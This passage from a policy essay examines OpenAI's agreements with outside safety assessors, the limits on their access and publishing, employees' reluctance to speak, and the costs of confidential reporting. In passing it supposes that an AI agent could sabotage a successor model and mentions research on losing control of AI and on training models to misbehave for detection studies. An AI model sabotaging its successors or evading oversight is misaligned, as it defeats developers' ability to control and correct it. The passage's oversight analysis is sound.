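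Still, assessors have less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

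Assessors may also be unable to publish what they learn. Apollo can't report something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than a complete veto, but a developer could still weaken a report by removing its evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its research.

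The terms were already in dispute in October. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publications, although Amodei and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

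Employees may be reluctant to speak to assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Former colleagues told one of the two that they were afraid to speak.

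Even full access would not guarantee reliable conclusions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says in the same article that results become less certain as evaluators move from one model to a system of many agents. Internal deployment increasingly involves such systems. An assessor may therefore be more confident about what permissions an agent has than about how it will use them.

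None of the terms above lets an assessor withdraw a permission or stop a model from running. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI decides what to do about any failures they uncover, unless a regulator or a court intervenes.

### Secrecy, cost and safety research

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A regulator can use the share of training changes that people review to judge how easily an agent might sabotage a successor, but a rival can use it to work out how far the company has automated its research. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one company moving computing power to internal use could push its competitors to do the same. They would publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted assessors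 in confidence. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercial secrets.

Confidential reports do more to prevent leaks to rivals than to help developers trust assessors, because an assessor that moves on to another developer still remembers what it saw. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch assessors at work and barring assessors from working for two developers at once. Employees may be less frank when they know a colleague is listening, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies or to earn a living as an independent assessor.

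A developer that has to report every weakness it finds may also look less hard for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could agree to keep some reviews confidential, but they accept that a regulator might still judge the developer's practices inadequate. They consider this risk smaller than the benefit of finding a weakness early. That is probably right for the public, but the company may weigh the two differently.

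Reporting looks manageable for the largest developers. Most of the cost would come at the beginning, when a company has to list its internal models and work out who is responsible for each report. After that, it could reuse the tests and documents it already produces. Delaney and colleagues would require a long report only after a large increase in capability or risk. But neither proposal estimates the money or staff time needed, and constant monitoring or government inspection would cost much more than a quarterly document.

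Limits on internal access could also slow safety research. Researchers sometimes need a helpful-only model to measure what a system can do without its refusals, or train a model to misbehave so they can study how to detect misbehavior. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly designed rule could discourage beneficial experiments. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper, following Pistillo, think this exemption protects experiments like these but doesn't cover AI that speeds up commercial development.

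A rule about permissions need not stop safety research, because researchers can study a dangerous model on computers that have no connection to the company's code or training systems. A complete halt disrupts this research more. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations as well as training and tool use, so it interrupted some of the tests that could have helped the company decide when to resume.
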